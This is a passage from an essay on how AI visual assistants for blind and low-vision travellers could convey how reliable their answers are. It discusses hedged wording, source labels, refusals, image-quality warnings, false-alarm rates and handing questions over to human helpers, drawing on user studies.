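The comparison also takes time to hear. In one of the researchers' examples, a description of a living room is 53 words long with the alternatives included, and 89 when it also gives the number of responses from each model that support a detail. At 150 words a minute, the longer version takes 36 seconds to hear instead of 21. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the list of nine descriptions too much to take in.

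Participants disagreed about how the program should show support for a claim. Five liked the model names best, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indicator, and two chose phrases such as "well-supported", which others found ambiguous. The study didn't compare how many errors people caught with each option, so these are only preferences.

Chen, Iyer and Pavel suggest that live video descriptions use a higher pitch or softer voice for doubtful claims, or a vibration when descriptions conflict during navigation. A change of tone takes no extra time, but users would have to learn what it meant and hear it over traffic. One participant strongly preferred words, having struggled with the sounds Seeing AI uses for darkness.

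### Naming the source and the date

A traveller who knows which model produced a claim still doesn't know whether it came from a map or a photograph. Labelling the source could help her even if the model became no more accurate. The assistant described earlier gets half its answers from map data and half from photographs. All the map answers are right, and 80% of the photograph answers are. If she followed 100 of its answers at the bus stop, she would gain no time overall. If the assistant labelled its sources and she followed only the 50 map answers, she would gain 250 minutes.

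There is little direct evidence that labels help people judge how reliable an answer is. One man confused StreetReaderAI's two sources even though they had separate voices, and few participants thought about the dates they could get by pressing a key. A label is probably more useful inside the answer, where the listener will hear it.

Suppose the woman asks about her bus stop and hears, "Your stop is outside the library. It has a shelter, and the pavement is clear." The three claims sound equally certain. A better answer would be:

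"The map shows your stop outside the library. A May 2024 photo seems to show a shelter. I can't tell whether the pavement is clear today."

This version has 27 words instead of 15, which adds about five seconds at 150 words a minute. She now knows that she can look up the location in a map app, that the shelter may be gone, and that she will have to use her cane for the rest. While walking, she might want only the part that affects her next few steps. No one has tested this wording with blind travellers.

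A label can also mislead her. In the Boston study, Google Maps got people close enough to a bus stop only about half the time, so "on the map" may sound more exact than it is. That is why the wording above gives the location only as "outside the library". A model could also mislabel a claim, for example by attributing to the map something it had guessed from a picture. The app's developers could reduce this risk by having ordinary software attach the label when it takes a fact from the database, instead of relying on the model to keep track of the source.

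### Declining to answer

An assistant can refuse to answer when its confidence is low. The app built for *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* could recognise 15 objects and answered "Don't know" when its confidence fell below a certain level.

That level is hard to set because the app usually doesn't know how serious a mistake would be for the person asking. An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth following at the café door but not at the bus stop. A 90% threshold would withhold answers that would have helped her find the door, while a 50% threshold would make her miss buses. For moderately doubtful answers, a hedge is therefore better than a refusal, because it leaves the decision to her. A refusal makes more sense when the model has no relevant information, such as when she asks for a bus timetable that it can't access.

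Apps also refuse to answer for reasons other than uncertainty. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app refused to read names or addresses on letters for some participants, but for others it read out salaries and medicine labels with full names on them. A user who hears only that the app can't help can't tell whether the print is illegible or the model is following a privacy rule. If she assumes that refusals always mean uncertainty, she may also put too much trust in the answers she gets.

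### Reporting a poor picture

A poor camera view makes an answer less reliable, but the user can try to improve the view if the aid describes the problem. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, people who got no specific feedback couldn't tell whether the photograph or the prediction was bad. A message such as "The sign is cut off on the left" would tell them what had gone wrong and which way to move the phone.

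Features of a picture can predict errors well. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an older test in which reading aids recognised 100% of the words on printed material such as magazines, but only 13% of those on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. A warning about curved surfaces would have separated good readings from bad ones very well. Blur and poor framing are probably weaker predictors now, because today's models can often read imperfect pictures.

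A navigation app should check both whether a picture is sharp and whether it shows what the user asked about. An answer based on a sharp picture can still be wrong, for example if a parked van hides the bench the user is looking for. If the app usually warns about blur, the user may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the answer is right.

### Too many warnings

People may stop listening to any of these warnings if they come too often. This problem gets worse as models improve. The table shows how a warning system that catches 80% of wrong answers, but also flags 10% of right ones, would handle 1,000 answers each from a weaker and a stronger assistant.

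| | Assistant right 80% of the time | Assistant right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about wrong answers | 160 | 24 |
| Warnings about right answers | 80 | 97 |
| Share of warnings that are justified | 67% | 20% |
| Answers without a warning that are right | 95% | 99% |

With the better assistant, four out of five warnings are false alarms, so a user could reasonably find them a nuisance. She would be right to ignore them at the café door, but she should check an answer with a warning before choosing a bus stop, because it is only 80% likely to be right. The best design would probably let her set how doubtful an answer must be to trigger a warning, or have the assistant ask what she plans to do with the answer.

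Audible warnings also make it harder for a traveller to hear the street. Zandi and colleagues report that a continuous stream of alerts can overload travellers and make them navigate worse. In the robot study, sighted participants found the most talkative version excessive, while the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. Two people are too few to show how much speech is too much, and they were in a hallway, where they didn't have to listen for cars.

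### Checks inside the app

An app can compare sources itself and alert the user only when the sources disagree, so the user doesn't have to check two apps. InSight does something similar when it matches the camera view against a map to correct the user's position.

With the two independent sources in the earlier example, the app would interrupt the user on 21% of questions. Since neither source is reliable when they disagree, the app should report the conflict instead of picking one answer without telling the user.

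If the second source often copied the first, the app would interrupt the user less often, but more of the answers it passed would be wrong. A developer who counted only interruptions might think this version was better, so developers would have to test the check on questions whose answers they know. The app should also name the two sources, so that a user who knows that both get their place data from the same database can give their agreement less weight.

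### Handing over to a person

When software can't settle a question, an app can offer to call someone. In *Layers of Image Description*, a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, Max Mode (2025) proposes involving a human when a mistake could affect safety, money, health or a legal decision. This is one person's rule of thumb, but like the thresholds, it requires better evidence when an error would do more harm.

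Many blind people already have such services on their phones. In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 83.1% of the 193 people who answered the questions on remote assistance used Be My Eyes in daily life, and 66.3% used Aira. But 54.1% used remote assistance only once a week or less. StreetReaderAI's users asked an average of 74 scored questions each. At the rate of disagreement in the example above, an app that called a person every time the sources disagreed would have made about 16 calls per user. Few users or volunteers would accept that many. To reduce the number, an app could call a person only when the sources disagree and the user has said that the answer matters.

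The person also has to look at new evidence, because an interpreter who reads from the same faulty map will repeat its error, as Corona found in Austin. It would help if the app sent the interpreter the question, the picture and the point in dispute. The traveller then wouldn't have to explain the problem again, and the interpreter would know that the map might show the stop in the wrong place.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind people were more aware of their surroundings when the helper was remote, although in-person help was faster and less error-prone.

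### What products do now

Most of these methods exist only in prototypes. According to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues*, a December 2026 news report on a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*, major commercial systems for blind people don't indicate how reliable each answer is. Some products offer partial help. For example, Gemini's Guided Vision tells users how to move the camera to get a better picture, but not how reliable its answer is.

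Commercial apps may encourage misplaced trust by giving overly long answers. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand blind users* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study that found Be My AI often gives lengthy answers instead of the specific information people need. If blind listeners respond to length as the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study did, the extra words take up their attention and make them more confident without helping them spot errors.

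Makers provide general warnings. Be My Eyes' terms forbid using the app to cross a street, while BlindSquare's guide tells users to judge for themselves whether its information is correct. The ban on crossings gives a clear instruction about a specific task. It is sensible because an assistant would have to be right 99.998% of the time, and nobody has shown that one is. Travellers lose little by obeying it because they can use their hearing and training instead.

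BlindSquare's advice applies equally to every answer, so it might make a user more cautious overall, but it can't help her tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Some evidence also suggests that people don't always follow general warnings. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues told participants not to make critical decisions based solely on the app, but participants still used it to identify medicines, confirm doses and check food for allergens. Some may have confirmed the answers elsewhere, which the instruction allowed. But people need to read labels despite the warning, and for some the app may be the only way to do so at home.

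### Who should do the checking?

A general warning that an answer may be wrong leaves blind and low-vision users to find errors that are hard for them to see. Alharbi and colleagues note that most explanation features from earlier research depend on sight.

Makers can measure reliability much more easily than travellers can. A traveller who wants to know whether an assistant meets the 90% threshold for bus stops needs about 29 right answers in a row, and has to check each one. A company could pay sighted testers to check thousands of answers, then publish the results for each kind of question, such as shop names, benches and distances. Chen, Iyer and Pavel suggest "nutrition labels" that list a model's strengths and weaknesses. A user who read such a label would know to be more careful about a small bike rack than about a large bus shelter, though not which particular answers were wrong.

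Makers have some reason to prefer the general warning, "This may be wrong," because it is always true. They don't know which street a user is on, how well she aimed the camera or how serious a mistake would be for her. A bad reliability cue could also do more harm than none. If answers labeled "I'm sure" were right only 80% of the time, people would sometimes follow them to the wrong bus stop.

These are good reasons to test a cue before releasing it, but they don't justify leaving users with only a general warning. Travellers know what a mistake would cost them, and makers can find out how likely one is, so it makes sense for each to supply what they know. Many of the people interviewed for *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* preferred to review their photographs and identify errors themselves, and often did so without sighted help. They would need better information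 from the app to do this well. One participant in *Say It My Way* wanted AI to be "very brutally honest". For the bus stop, that would mean telling users that the photograph is old and that nobody has checked the pavement today.
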